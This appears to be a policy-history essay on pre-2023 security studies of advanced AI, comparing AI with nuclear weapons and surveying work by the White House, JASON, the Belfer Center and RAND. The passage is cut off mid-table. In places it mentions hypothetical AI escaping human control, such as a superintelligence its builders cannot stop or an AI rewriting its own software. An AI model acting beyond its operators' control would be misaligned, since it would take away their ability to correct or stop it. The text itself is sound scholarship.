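# Security studies before 2023 that took transformative AI and catastrophic accidents seriously

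## How security analysts treated advanced AI before 2023

Armed forces have paid for research on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s, and for most of that time writers on security treated it as a set of tools for tasks such as scheduling supplies, picking out targets in photographs or steering aircraft. Few wrote about machines that might match or surpass human intelligence, and most of those who did set the subject aside as science fiction or too distant to plan for. Official interest grew sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but some analysts had already taken very advanced AI, or catastrophic accidents with simpler AI, seriously. They worked at Harvard's Belfer Center, RAND, Oxford, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

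### Terms

Narrow AI does one task or a limited range of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering email. General AI, or AGI, can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at all important intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because AGI could work on improving AI.

In 2018, Oxford researchers used "transformative AI" to mean advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, whether or not it is general. A narrow system that could find every submarine in the ocean might qualify.

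An AI accident is unintended harm from an AI system, as opposed to deliberate misuse. Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Many accidents involve no loss of control because the operators notice the fault and switch the system off. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, and existential risk is the part that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future.

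### Who writes security studies, and for whom

Think tanks research policy for officials, legislators' staff, military officers and journalists, most of whom only have time for a summary and a list of recommendations. A think tank is useful to these readers when it has worked out the options before a decision is due. This probably discourages long treatments of anything thirty years away, because a reader who has to settle a budget this year may stop reading.

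The client of a commissioned study sets its questions and scope. The authors can reach conclusions the client dislikes, but they cannot easily change the subject. A research agenda is written for researchers, students choosing a topic, and the foundations that fund them. It lists open questions and suggests what to study. It may contain no advice to governments, so counting the laws it led to would be a poor way to judge it.

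### The usual view in two official texts

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The council's AI subcommittee included the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency as well as civilian departments. Before the report came out, the White House science office held five public workshops, one of them on safety and control, and collected 161 written responses.

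The council described an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs design successively better AIs until machines far surpass people in intelligence. It said that in the worst outcome humans would lose control of their destiny or die out, but concluded that such distant worries should have "little impact on current policy".

Part of the case was about timing. The council accepted what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and the covering letter called machines of broadly human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. The field's history gave reason to doubt forecasts of rapid progress. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat humans at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. A review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 found that most predicted general AI within the next 20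 years. Each success in narrow AI had also needed its own methods, so many successes did not amount to a general ability.

The better argument did not depend on dates. The council reasoned that, whether or not the fears were justified, the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term: tackle the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. This argument holds for those measures, but it fails for any measure that takes many years to prepare and is worth having only if general AI arrives, such as an agreement between rival states on how to handle it. The council's recommendations on international cooperation covered a general strategy of engagement and also collaboration on research.

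The council hedged by citing a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, and by recommending that officials watch for milestones and report them to senior leaders. Researchers at the workshops had suggested watching for a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely structured tasks, a single method that did the work of several, and progress on transfer learning. With transfer learning, a model that has learned to translate English into Spanish learns to translate Chinese into French, or to write Russian poetry, much faster. Language models could do this sort of thing within a few years. In its recommendations on monitoring, the council did not name a policy to adopt once a milestone was reached.

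The council said more about accidents. It reproduced a list of problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The problems involved a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or disable its own vision so that it wouldn't find any mess. The council called for a mature field of AI safety engineering, modeled on safety engineering for aircraft and power plants.

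People who worried about superintelligence disagreed over the White House report on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, called the report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and singled out its advice to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to a passage comparing the promise of AI with that of mobile computing. He suspected that White House staff knew the comparison understated AI's impact but did not want to alarm the public.

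Three months later, a more technical text, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), reached a similar position. JASON is a historically secretive group of scientists that advises the American government, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office had commissioned the report. *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017), an item in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter Secrecy News, drew public attention to it.

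The client was keener on general AI than the advisers turned out to be. Pentagon officials wrote in the commission that "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence", and they attached four questions, which JASON answered in a few lines each:

- Had there been the breakthroughs that a machine would need to acquire knowledge in a general way? Generally speaking, no.
- Could machines reason and plan in large, uncertain, open settings? In some, notably driving in cities, but not because anyone had created elements of general intelligence.
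- Did researchers understand social cognition well enough to build systems that users would trust, and that could represent their users' goals? On trust, no. On goals, there was considerable potential.
- Could anyone verify that such systems would do what people wanted? The methods were immature.

JASON doubted the frightening predictions about AI mainly because they concerned general AI, while the rapid progress came from deep learning. In deep learning, networks of many layers learn patterns from large amounts of data, and progress came one domain at a time. General AI was a small research area with little to show. JASON's evidence was that computers had beaten champions at games without having general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching very fast, though people had once thought that chess required subtle human strategy. That year a *New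 York Times* article said that a computer beating a human champion at Go would be a sign of intelligence approaching the real thing. Google's AlphaGo did so in 2016 by combining neural networks, reinforcement learning and a massive search, without any breakthrough in general cognition.

The word "autonomy" caused a related confusion. An unmanned aircraft that refuels itself in flight follows a complicated set of rules but does not choose its own aims. JASON judged that weapons of this type were not even a small step towards machines that would choose their own. It advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on general AI "modest" and to put significant support into AI that augments human performance.

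Press coverage made the study sound more sweeping than it was. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quoted JASON's phrase "at best uninformed" about claims of an existential threat. JASON had written that such claims seem so "to most computer scientists". The phrase appears in the study's introduction but in none of its eleven formal findings.

JASON was blunt about the faults of existing systems. In one example, a network recognised a photograph of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After researchers added a pattern too faint to change what a person sees, the network identified the image as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. The scientists wrote that pockets of error like this will always exist in a model with millions of dimensions, and that mistakes a business might accept were likely to be intolerable in a weapon. They thought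 the problem could block military use of deep learning altogether.

JASON's judgment that deep learning might affect general AI "only modestly" has aged worst. JASON had reasons to doubt it at the time. Its members pointed out that neural networks had been a backwater before becoming the hottest subject in the field. They also discussed a photograph of a street musician and asked whether a passer-by would put money in the bag. No machine could answer that in 2016, but they allowed that deep learning might do so with enough data on human behaviour. The general-purpose language models of the 2020s came from combining deep networks with very large data sets.

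The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (April 2018) summarized the usual view in one sentence, reporting general agreement among experts that general AI was "many decades" away. It then discussed budgets, procurement and autonomous weapons.

### An exception in The Hague

De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) treated superintelligence as a subject for defence planning in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, written for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, with money from the Dutch defence ministry. Their central table sets narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence against four layers of defence: the armed forces, the ministry, the other security bodies of government, and a wider network of partners outside it. Most writing on military AI, they observed, covered only one cell of that table, the use of narrow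 AI to help existing forces do their existing jobs. They applied to defence planning the same survey that the White House council had called highly uncertain. Its median dates for human-level machine intelligence, 2022 for a 10 per cent chance and 2040 for a 50 per cent chance, both fell within the expected life of major equipment that armed forces were then buying. They expected superintelligence fairly soon after general AI and thought it might threaten human survival. The last of their seven recommendations was that defence organisations start thinking about superintelligence and talk to the people who already had, which might also open a channel to China and Russia. They suggested that small and medium-sized powers could take the initiative. They went no further than these suggestions, and although they called in the table for a "fundamental rethink of defense" in the face of superintelligence,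 their detailed examples concern jobs such as translation, planning and medical evacuation.

### Five questions on engagement

Authors can mention superintelligence without using it in their analysis. The table compares the three texts just described on five questions that help distinguish real engagement from a mention.

| Do the authors... | National Science and Technology Council | JASON | De Spiegeleire and colleagues |
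|---|---|---|---|
| name superintelligence? | Yes | Findings and recommendations stop at general AI | Yes |
| define it? | Loosely, as machines beyond human understanding or control | No | Yes, as machine intelligence above the human level at any task |
| judge its likelihood or timing? | General AI decades away; an intelligence explosion "far from certain" | No sign of a revolution even in general AI | Soon after general AI, which most experts expected by mid-century |
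| trace its consequences? | In one paragraph, as far as extinction | Only by quoting the fears of others | Briefly, including a threat to human survival |
| recommend anything because of it? | Some research on longer-term capabilities | A modest research budget for general AI | Start thinking, and open a dialogue |

The last two questions are the most demanding because they require more than a mention of superintelligence. To trace its consequences, a security analyst has to work out how it would alter deterrence, alliances or command. To make a recommendation, the analyst has to propose that somebody commit time or money. The questions measure only how a study treats superintelligence. A study of military accidents may not discuss it and still matter a great deal, because unintelligent systems can also kill people.

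### Three kinds of influence

Citations are the easiest kind of influence to count. A citation shows that a later author, reporter or official knew of a work, but not that they read it closely or agreed with it. The press treatment of JASON's phrase is a clear example.

A work achieves more when a government, armed force or company adopts its recommendations. It can also lead to a new research group, or its authors and their students may go on to hold office and bring its ideas with them. This influence can take a decade to appear and often goes uncited. It is also hard to credit to a single text, since able people might have reached those positions without it.

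Adoption is the kind of influence most open to false claims, because a recommendation may be carried out for reasons unrelated to the report. For example, Recommendation 15 of the White House council's October 2016 report asked the president's office to publish a follow-on study of automation and jobs by the end of the year. The White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* on 20 December, and the announcement mentioned the recommendation. But the October report's covering letter had already promised the study "in the coming months", so the administration was going to publish it anyway.

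It is hard to show that work done outside government influenced policy, usually because several groups ask for the same thing. In 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of advisers led by Eric Schmidt, then head of Google's parent company, recommended a Pentagon centre for AI. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2018 that the Pentagon had not yet acted on the idea. A think tank that proposed such a centre in the meantime was repeating an existing recommendation, and could claim little credit if one later opened. Better evidence of influence would be an official citing the work as a reason for a decision, or a policy that adopts a measure nobody else had proposed, in the original wording.

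## The Belfer Center study of 2017: AI compared with nuclear weapons

In January 2017 JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on general AI modest. Six months later Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, in which two recent Harvard graduate students, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan (2017), argued that AI could change national security as much as nuclear weapons had.

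They wrote it for Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research on new technology for the American intelligence agencies. Matheny had worked at Oxford University, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a career summary on file with Congress. In 2007 he had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, so he was unlikely to object to a chapter on catastrophes. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, reviewed the draft. Matheny later founded CSET and went on to run RAND, while Allen went to work on AI at the Pentagon.

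Allen and Chan expected AI to change three things. The first was military superiority, partly because AI would make existing weapons cheap enough for weak states and armed groups. A long-range delivery drone can also carry a bomb. Software sold on the black market might replace skilled teams of hackers who spend months inside a target's network.

The study also predicted that intelligence agencies would have far more data to work with, but that forged audio and video would make lies more persuasive. The prediction about forgery was a good one, since the word "deepfake" only came into use at the end of 2017. The study cited a forecast by the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by mid-century. It warned that automation could bring rich countries something like the "resource curse", in which a government funded by oil has little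 need of its citizens' labour and neglects them.

### The Pentagon's summer study

Allen and Chan drew on a 2016 summer study of AI run by the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small office that compares the long-term strengths of the United States and its rivals. Matthew Daniels, who chaired the study, was an adviser to the office's director and later became the Pentagon's first technical director for machine learning and AI, according to his official U.S. Department of War biography, *Matthew Daniels*.

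A later paper gives some idea of what the summer study contributed. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, acknowledged that their work had "benefitted directly" from it, and they thanked Allen for comments on their drafts. They objected to analyses that treat AI as a way to make each side's aircraft and businesses ten per cent faster. In their view a major innovation changes what makes a country powerful, and it can do this in three ways:

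- It creates new sources of power. Railways made a country's access to steel far more important, and nuclear weapons did the same for uranium.
- It changes how much the old sources count. Modern navies reduced the protection that oceans had given.
- It changes what states try to do. Before the Industrial Revolution, conquest was a main route to wealth, because farms and workshops could not become much more productive. Afterwards a state could also grow rich by building factories.

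Allen and Chan had made a similar argument four years earlier. They compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and concluded that population would matter less to national power, so a small country with a lead in AI could have influence far beyond its size. Daniels and Chang took a historical parallel from Andrew Marshall, the founding director of the Office of Net Assessment. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one. The summer study probably explains some of the similarity between the two papers, although the comparison with the Industrial Revolution was already widespread.

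### Four technologies, five traits and a scorecard

Allen and Chan chose four earlier technologies that had transformed national security: nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They described each by its destructive potential, its cost, its complexity, its usefulness to both civilians and soldiers (dual use), and the difficulty of monitoring what other countries were doing with it. They then graded the American government's handling of each on three goals: keeping the country's technological lead, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and limiting catastrophic risk.

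The three goals often conflict, as the scorecard showed. In 1946, for example, the British government let Rolls-Royce sell its Nene jet engine to the Soviet Union. The sale was good for exports, but Soviet engineers copied the engine, and a few years later the copy powered the MiG-15 fighters that shot down allied aircraft over Korea. Allen and Chan used the case to argue that a government must both promote a dual-use industry and restrain it.

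The Belfer Center study concluded that a ban on military AI was unrealistic and that governments should aim for safe and effective management. Its evidence was an international declaration of 1899 against bombing from the air, which did not prevent air warfare in the First World War. But this example is better evidence that governments were unwilling to promise restraint than that they broke a promise. The declaration, which covered balloons and "new methods of a similar nature", was due to lapse after five years, and Germany, France and Russia stayed out when other countries renewed it in 1907.

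In the biotechnology case, by contrast, the United States developed germ weapons for a quarter of a century and then gave them up in 1969. Allen and Chan attributed the change to self-interest, because as such weapons became cheaper and simpler, they offered more to America's weaker enemies than to America. They concluded that a country's interests change along with a technology, and that the country can sometimes influence the change. Their example was investment in stealth aircraft, which shifted the balance between attack and defence and gave the United States a lasting lead.

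### Why AI could be the "worst-case scenario"

The five traits allow a direct comparison between AI and nuclear weapons.

| Trait | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | One weapon can destroy a city | High at worst, depending on what the system controls |
| Cost | Billions of dollars for a first weapon | Varies widely, and some dangerous uses could be cheap |
| Complexity | Large industrial plants and thousands of specialists | Varies widely, and people can use software they could not have written |
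| Dual use | Power stations share much of the science, but a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium | Very high, because the same methods steer a delivery drone and an armed one |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Moderate, because reactors, enrichment plants and tests leave physical traces | High, because code is easy to hide and copy |

Nuclear weapons are extremely destructive, but the other four traits have helped to contain them. Usually only a state can afford the plants, and inspectors know roughly what to look for. Most biological and cyber weapons are cheaper and easier to hide, but no cyberattack has yet killed people on the scale of a nuclear strike. Allen and Chan called AI a potential "worst-case scenario" because it might combine great destructive power with low cost, low complexity, wide civilian use and poor visibility. Governments could not then rely on any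 natural obstacle to slow its spread.

Allen and Chan illustrated the cost trait by comparing a high-end military aircraft, at about $100 million, with a good small drone, at about $1,000. They concluded that the price of one aircraft would buy a million drones, but it would buy only 100,000. A force of that size would still be a serious threat, but $1,000 covers only a consumer model, without a warhead, protection against jamming, or anyone to launch it.

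Events supported the general idea. Ukraine built well over a million drones in 2024, many for a few hundred dollars each. But human pilots steered most of them by video link, and the low price came from cheap electronics. AI contributed little to it.

The cost and complexity ratings look less reliable for the most advanced AI. Daniels and Chang reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. They also reported that the United States and its allies held the key inputs for making the best AI chips. Developing an advanced model, like building a bomb, therefore requires enormous sums and equipment that few suppliers can provide. Once the model exists, though, a thief can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. The "worst-case" profile fits the use of AI better than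 its development, and a policy aimed at chips has more leverage than Allen and Chan allowed.

### Nuclear submarines and nuclear bombs

The study's most useful evidence on safety is a comparison of the American armed forces' two main uses of nuclear technology, ship propulsion and bombs. The two uses have sharply different safety records.

The Navy's first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955, and the Navy has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the reactor programme for more than three decades. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian atomic energy agency, so he could settle most disputes between them himself. His office controlled reactor design and crew training, and he personally interviewed the officers who wanted to serve on the submarines.

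Nuclear weapons had a much worse accident record. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with them between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One of them went through most of the steps needed to explode. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical parts of American nuclear weapons, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons also crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium both times.

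Commanders wanted bombs that would always work when the president ordered an attack, and every added safety device was one more part that might fail. Engineers at Sandia devised a much safer electrical system in the early 1970s, but in 1990 much of the stockpile still lacked it. The engineers could recommend the change, but they did not have Rickover's power to insist on it.

Allen and Chan found that in all four of their cases, safety improved when the government created an organisation with the formal job of improving it and gave that organisation enough resources. They counted talented staff and the "authority and access to win bureaucratic fights" among these resources. Such fights can be hard even for a president. Daniels and Chang gave the example of Eisenhower, who had to press the Air Force directly before it would take up long-range missiles alongside its bombers.

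Two other naval episodes support this explanation. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard, probably after a pipe burst. Rickover's office was responsible for the reactor but not for the rest of the boat. The Navy then set up SUBSAFE, a programme to certify the hull and the systems that keep water out, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. The Soviet navy had nothing comparable to Rickover's office, and its nuclear submarines suffered several fatal reactor accidents, including one aboard the K-19 in 1961.

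Rickover also had some advantages that a safety officer for bombs lacked. A faulty reactor makes a submarine useless, so safety and performance mostly went together, whereas making a bomb safer could make it less likely to work. The submarine's crew also lived beside the reactor, which gave them a strong reason to take care. Rickover's organisation therefore doesn't explain all of the difference, but the *Thresher* episode suggests that it explains a good deal, because the same service, with the same motives, did better after it created a safety programme.

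An AI safety office would also start with less knowledge than Rickover's engineers, who understood reactor physics well enough to calculate how a reactor would behave. Daniels and Chang quoted the computer scientist Michael Jordan, who compared building large AI systems to building bridges before civil engineering existed. A safety office can't enforce good practice unless somebody knows what it is. Allen and Chan partly addressed this problem by calling for research as well as safety offices.

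### How far Allen and Chan dealt with superintelligence

The Belfer Center study took superintelligence seriously. It said that "speculative but plausible hypotheses" suggested that general AI, and especially superintelligence, was a potentially existential threat to humanity. This went much further than JASON had earlier that year. The study spent little space defining superintelligence and assumed, as the White House council had, that general AI was decades away.

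Superintelligence comes up again in the lesson on radical policy, where Allen and Chan observed that radical technology leads governments to consider radical ideas. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority that would own the dangerous plants in every country, and offered to give up its own bombs eventually. Around the same time, some prominent Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Allen and Chan expected governments to consider measures on AI that might be just as drastic. A government that believed a rival was close to superintelligence would have a strong motive to consider them, but Allen and Chan did not work out what it might do or how its rivals would respond.

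The Belfer Center study also raised the question of how the government would know that general AI was near. This is a practical question, because intelligence agencies exist to answer similar questions about foreign weapons. Like the White House council's discussion of milestones, the study did not specify what officials should do when the warning came.

None of the 11 recommendations depends on superintelligence, which is easy to check by supposing that general AI is impossible. War games, more money for basic research, defences against hostile AI and tools for detecting forged video would all still be worth having. So would the safety offices and the fail-safe research. The recommendation closest to the subject is the second, which asked the Pentagon to fund varied, long-term strategic analysis of AI. An analyst could have used that money to study superintelligence, but could equally have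 spent it on the future of drones. (The fifth recommendation asked for larger research budgets at several agencies, one of which was the client's own.)

On the five questions, Allen and Chan did well at naming superintelligence and reasonably well at judging its likelihood, but they traced its consequences only briefly and based no recommendations on it. The five traits may be part of the reason. They describe how much harm a technology can do and how easily it spreads, but not whether its owners can control it. The omission matters little for a bomb, which has no plans of its own, but the central fear about superintelligence is that its builders could not direct or stop it.

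### Objections to the nuclear comparison

No single event has shown the world what AI can do in war. Hiroshima made the importance of the atomic bomb obvious, and political leaders began to discuss international control within months. AI has advanced through many smaller steps, each of which officials can treat as another software improvement. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 surprised the public, but it did not demonstrate a weapon.

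One reply is that aircraft and cyber operations also developed gradually, and Allen and Chan included both, so their argument does not rest on nuclear weapons alone. Another is that Hiroshima did less for arms control than people often assume. The superpowers did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and years of public alarm about fallout. A dramatic demonstration may help bring about an agreement, but in this case it was not enough by itself.

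The role of private companies is a larger difference. The American government owned the bomb project from the start, and the companies that worked on it were contractors. With AI, companies own the technology and do most of the research. Allen and Chan wrote that private funding for AI dwarfed the government's and that relations between the government and some leading laboratories were "fraught with tension". In 2018 Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video, and the company decided not to renew it.

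The aerospace and cyber cases are more helpful here because commercial firms led much of the work in both, but they are less helpful on safety. Regulators made civil aviation very safe, but only after many crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. In the submarine example, the government owns the reactor, employs the crew and can keep the ship in port. A Pentagon safety office would have those powers over military systems but not over a model that a company sells to the public.

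Allen and Chan's choice of cases also limits what the comparison can prove. All four technologies transformed national security, so they cannot show whether AI will. Testing that would also require failures, such as the nuclear-powered bomber, which the United States cancelled in 1961 after spending about a billion dollars on it. But Allen and Chan were mainly asking how a government should manage AI if it proves transformative, and successful technologies are the right ones to study for that purpose. The contrast between submarines and bombs also avoids the problem, because it compares good and bad results from a single technology.

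Other writers thought AI should not be compared with a weapon at all. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI has more in common with electricity or the combustion engine, which changed war by changing almost everything. Daniels and Chang similarly compared it with the Industrial Revolution. These comparisons describe the spread of AI better than the nuclear one does, and they explain why nobody expects a treaty to abolish it. The nuclear comparison is still more useful for understanding accidents and crises, because electricity never threatened to kill millions of people within hours.

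### Press and Congress

Defense & Aerospace Report's *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (2017) announced the study on 18 July and mostly reproduced its overview. Later articles gave very different impressions of it. Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017) began with war games, the first of the 11 recommendations, and assured readers that AI was far from consciousness or from replacing soldiers. It also covered a question-and-answer session on Reddit, in which Allen complained that the White House had yet to address the military side of AI.

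The Washington Times (2017) focused more on the frightening parts. It listed robot assassins, driverless car bombs and swarms of exploding drones, and quoted the sentence about an existential threat as a warning that AI could "spin out of control". That sentence doesn't specify how the threat would arise. As with JASON's remark about uninformed fears, a reporter gave one line more weight than the study did, though here the line also brought the subject to people who would not have read the 132-page report.

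The study also reached Congress through the Congressional Research Service, which cited it in its 2018 report of the same title, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. The first version of that report said that a small number of analysts expected AI to have minimal impact on combat, while a "larger number" expected an effect that was at least evolutionary, if not revolutionary. By November 2019 the Service had changed "larger number" to "most". Allen and Chan, who called the implications of AI revolutionary, were at the bolder end of that range. The citations of their study show that it had become part of the standard reading on the subject.

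Harvard and the study's sponsor stayed in touch. The Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* records an event at the university where Matheny spoke while he still ran IARPA. Eric Rosenbach, the center's co-director and a former chief of staff at the Pentagon, moderated it. Such contacts may have spread the study's ideas more effectively than the newspapers did, but they leave little evidence.

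### What became of the recommendations on catastrophic risk

Recommendations 8 to 10 dealt with treaties, safety organisations and fail-safe research. Governments have since acted in all three areas, though usually less strongly than Allen and Chan wanted, and nobody can trace those actions to their work.

The tenth recommendation was for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's main sponsor of experimental technology, to fund research on fail-safe systems and "safety-for-performance" technology. Fail-safe systems stop or fall back to something harmless when they go wrong, while safety-for-performance technology gives up some capability in return for safer behaviour. DARPA has funded a good deal of related work. In August 2017 it invited proposals for Assured Autonomy, a programme to check that vehicles and other machines stay safe while they continue to learn,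 and in 2019 it began another on protecting AI from deliberate deception. Officials had almost certainly planned Assured Autonomy before the Belfer study came out, because an agency needs more than the month between the two to design a research programme.

The government has made the least progress on the ninth recommendation, which was to create dedicated AI safety organisations in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. In 2018 the Pentagon opened a joint centre for AI, but its main task was to get the armed forces to use the technology. The centre did some work on testing and ethics, and in 2022 the Pentagon merged it into a larger office with a similar purpose. The National Security Agency opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to protect AI systems from theft and attack rather than to prevent accidents.

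The AI Safety Institute opened the same year at the Department of Commerce, which renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It tests companies' models largely by agreement with them and has no authority over military systems. None of these offices has had anything like Rickover's control over design, training and operation. If Allen and Chan were right that authority made the difference, the government has not applied most of their safety lesson.

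The study's eighth recommendation was that the National Security Council and the State Department work out which uses of AI the United States should try to restrict by treaty. As of 2026, no treaty in force specifically limits the military use of AI. In 2023 the State Department launched a political declaration on responsible military use, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, but it is not legally binding. An early version included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, which the State Department dropped before other countries signed up.

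In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. China did not make a matching statement at the time. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their public accounts of the meeting.

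It was the first limit on the military use of AI that the two countries had agreed on, and it covered the use that would come first under Allen and Chan's comparison. It was also very narrow, because the leaders spoke only about the decision to launch. They did not mention the software that detects an incoming attack, sorts the evidence or suggests a response, although errors there could lead a human to make the wrong decision. They also agreed on no way to verify compliance. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot show whether an officer or a program is choosing the targets, the difficulty that Allen and Chan described with their fifth trait.

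## RAND's 2018 paper on AI and the risk of nuclear war

Allen and Chan used nuclear weapons as a comparison. Nine months after their study came out, Geist and Lohn asked how AI might affect the nuclear balance in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). They worked at RAND, the Californian research organisation that did much of the early American thinking about deterrence. They concluded that by 2040 AI could make nuclear war more likely even without controlling any weapons. It might be enough for one government to fear that a rival's software could find its missiles.

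Edward Geist is a historian of Russia who had held two fellowships in nuclear security, and Andrew Lohn is an engineer who later moved to CSET. RAND paid for their paper from donations and its own income, as part of a project on the security problems of 2040. No government agency commissioned it, so Geist and Lohn could have written as much about superintelligence as they liked.

### Three workshops

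The paper grew out of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. The first, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers who worked on nuclear weapons or AI. They began with world politics, on the premise that this is easier to predict than AI. In one scenario, Russia gained a significant lead over the United States in long-range nuclear weapons by the early 2030s, and in another, China matched both. In a third, Pakistan used small nuclear weapons to make India withdraw an invading army. In the last, a collapsing North Korean regime attacked South Korea, Japan and China. The participants worked out what forces each country would have and which uses of AI might tempt it.

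The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants. Seven described themselves as working on AI, five on national security, three on both and four on neither. They disagreed about whether AI would let a state track and target its enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought it would. Another group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to make convincing fakes by trying to fool another. That group thought most machine learning was inherently open to such deception, which a state could use to hide its launchers.

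The third workshop took place at RAND's office in Arlington, Virginia. Of its 15 participants, eight concentrated on nuclear issues, five on AI (mostly AI policy) and two on how the Pentagon buys weapons. Some came from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. RAND asked them how they would stop an enemy from using AI to find American nuclear forces, and they suggested attacking the enemy's sensors and communications rather than its AI. They also saw many vulnerabilities in the programme to modernise American nuclear forces, but no obviously better alternative. One group suggested that an AI system could run an arms control treaty by itself, checking compliance and ruling on violations.

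The three workshops, with fifty seats in total, were a good source of ideas but a poor measure of expert opinion. Geist and Lohn did not report how many people held each view, and the workshop rules kept speakers anonymous. Geist and Lohn also warned that participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most people in their fields, so those who expected AI to change little may have been under-represented. The paper's main analysis leaves out superintelligence, even though such a group was more likely than most to take it seriously.

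### Retaliation and three kinds of stability

Deterrence means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening to retaliate. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive the enemy's first attack, so nuclear powers want second-strike forces. Missiles in fixed silos became vulnerable as warheads grew more accurate, so the major powers came to rely on submarines. Russia and China also rely heavily on mobile launchers.

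Geist and Lohn distinguished three kinds of strategic stability:

- First-strike stability exists when no state can attack out of the blue without a serious fear of devastating retaliation.
- Crisis stability exists when leaders in a confrontation can avoid or manage escalation, even though they are afraid to back down.
- Arms race stability exists when neither side's forces have a weakness that the other could exploit by building more or better weapons.

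A policy that strengthens one kind of stability can weaken another. A promise of massive automatic retaliation strengthens first-strike stability, but in a crisis it could turn a false alarm into a war. In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty judged it a false alarm. Late in the Cold War, Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", that would launch the surviving missiles if it lost contact with the country's leaders. They seem to have preferred a version that left the decision to officers.

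AI could upset this balance long before it made a nuclear war winnable. In November 2015 Russian television showed plans for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry an enormous warhead to the American coast. The drone would have to find its own way past the defences, because communication underwater is difficult. Geist and Lohn thought that Russia probably meant it as a last resort for retaliating after an American first strike, but Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

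### Four futures and three camps

The workshop participants were familiar with four views of how AI might develop by 2040. Geist and Lohn did not think anyone could rigorously justify choosing one over the others.

- Superintelligence: an intelligence explosion, perhaps lasting only hours or minutes, leaves humans hopelessly outmatched.
- Limited breakout: AI makes a sudden leap, for example by rewriting its own software until it reaches the limits of its hardware, but stays below human level in at least some respects.
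- Continuous incremental progress: AI arrives at much the same point by small steps. The authors called this arguably the most plausible reading of recent trends.
- Plateau: progress stalls once existing methods mature or computer hardware stops improving.

The paper concentrates on two scenarios for AI, limited breakout and incremental progress, which would affect nuclear security in much the same way. According to its summary, stalled AI development would change little. But the authors later conceded that a plateau might come after considerable progress and bring many of the same problems, so it deserved more attention than they gave it.

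They also sorted the experts into three camps.

| Camp | If AI improves greatly but still makes mistakes | If superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Complacents | The data are too poor and the problems too complex for AI to upset the nuclear balance | It probably won't, but it would probably be safer than humans |
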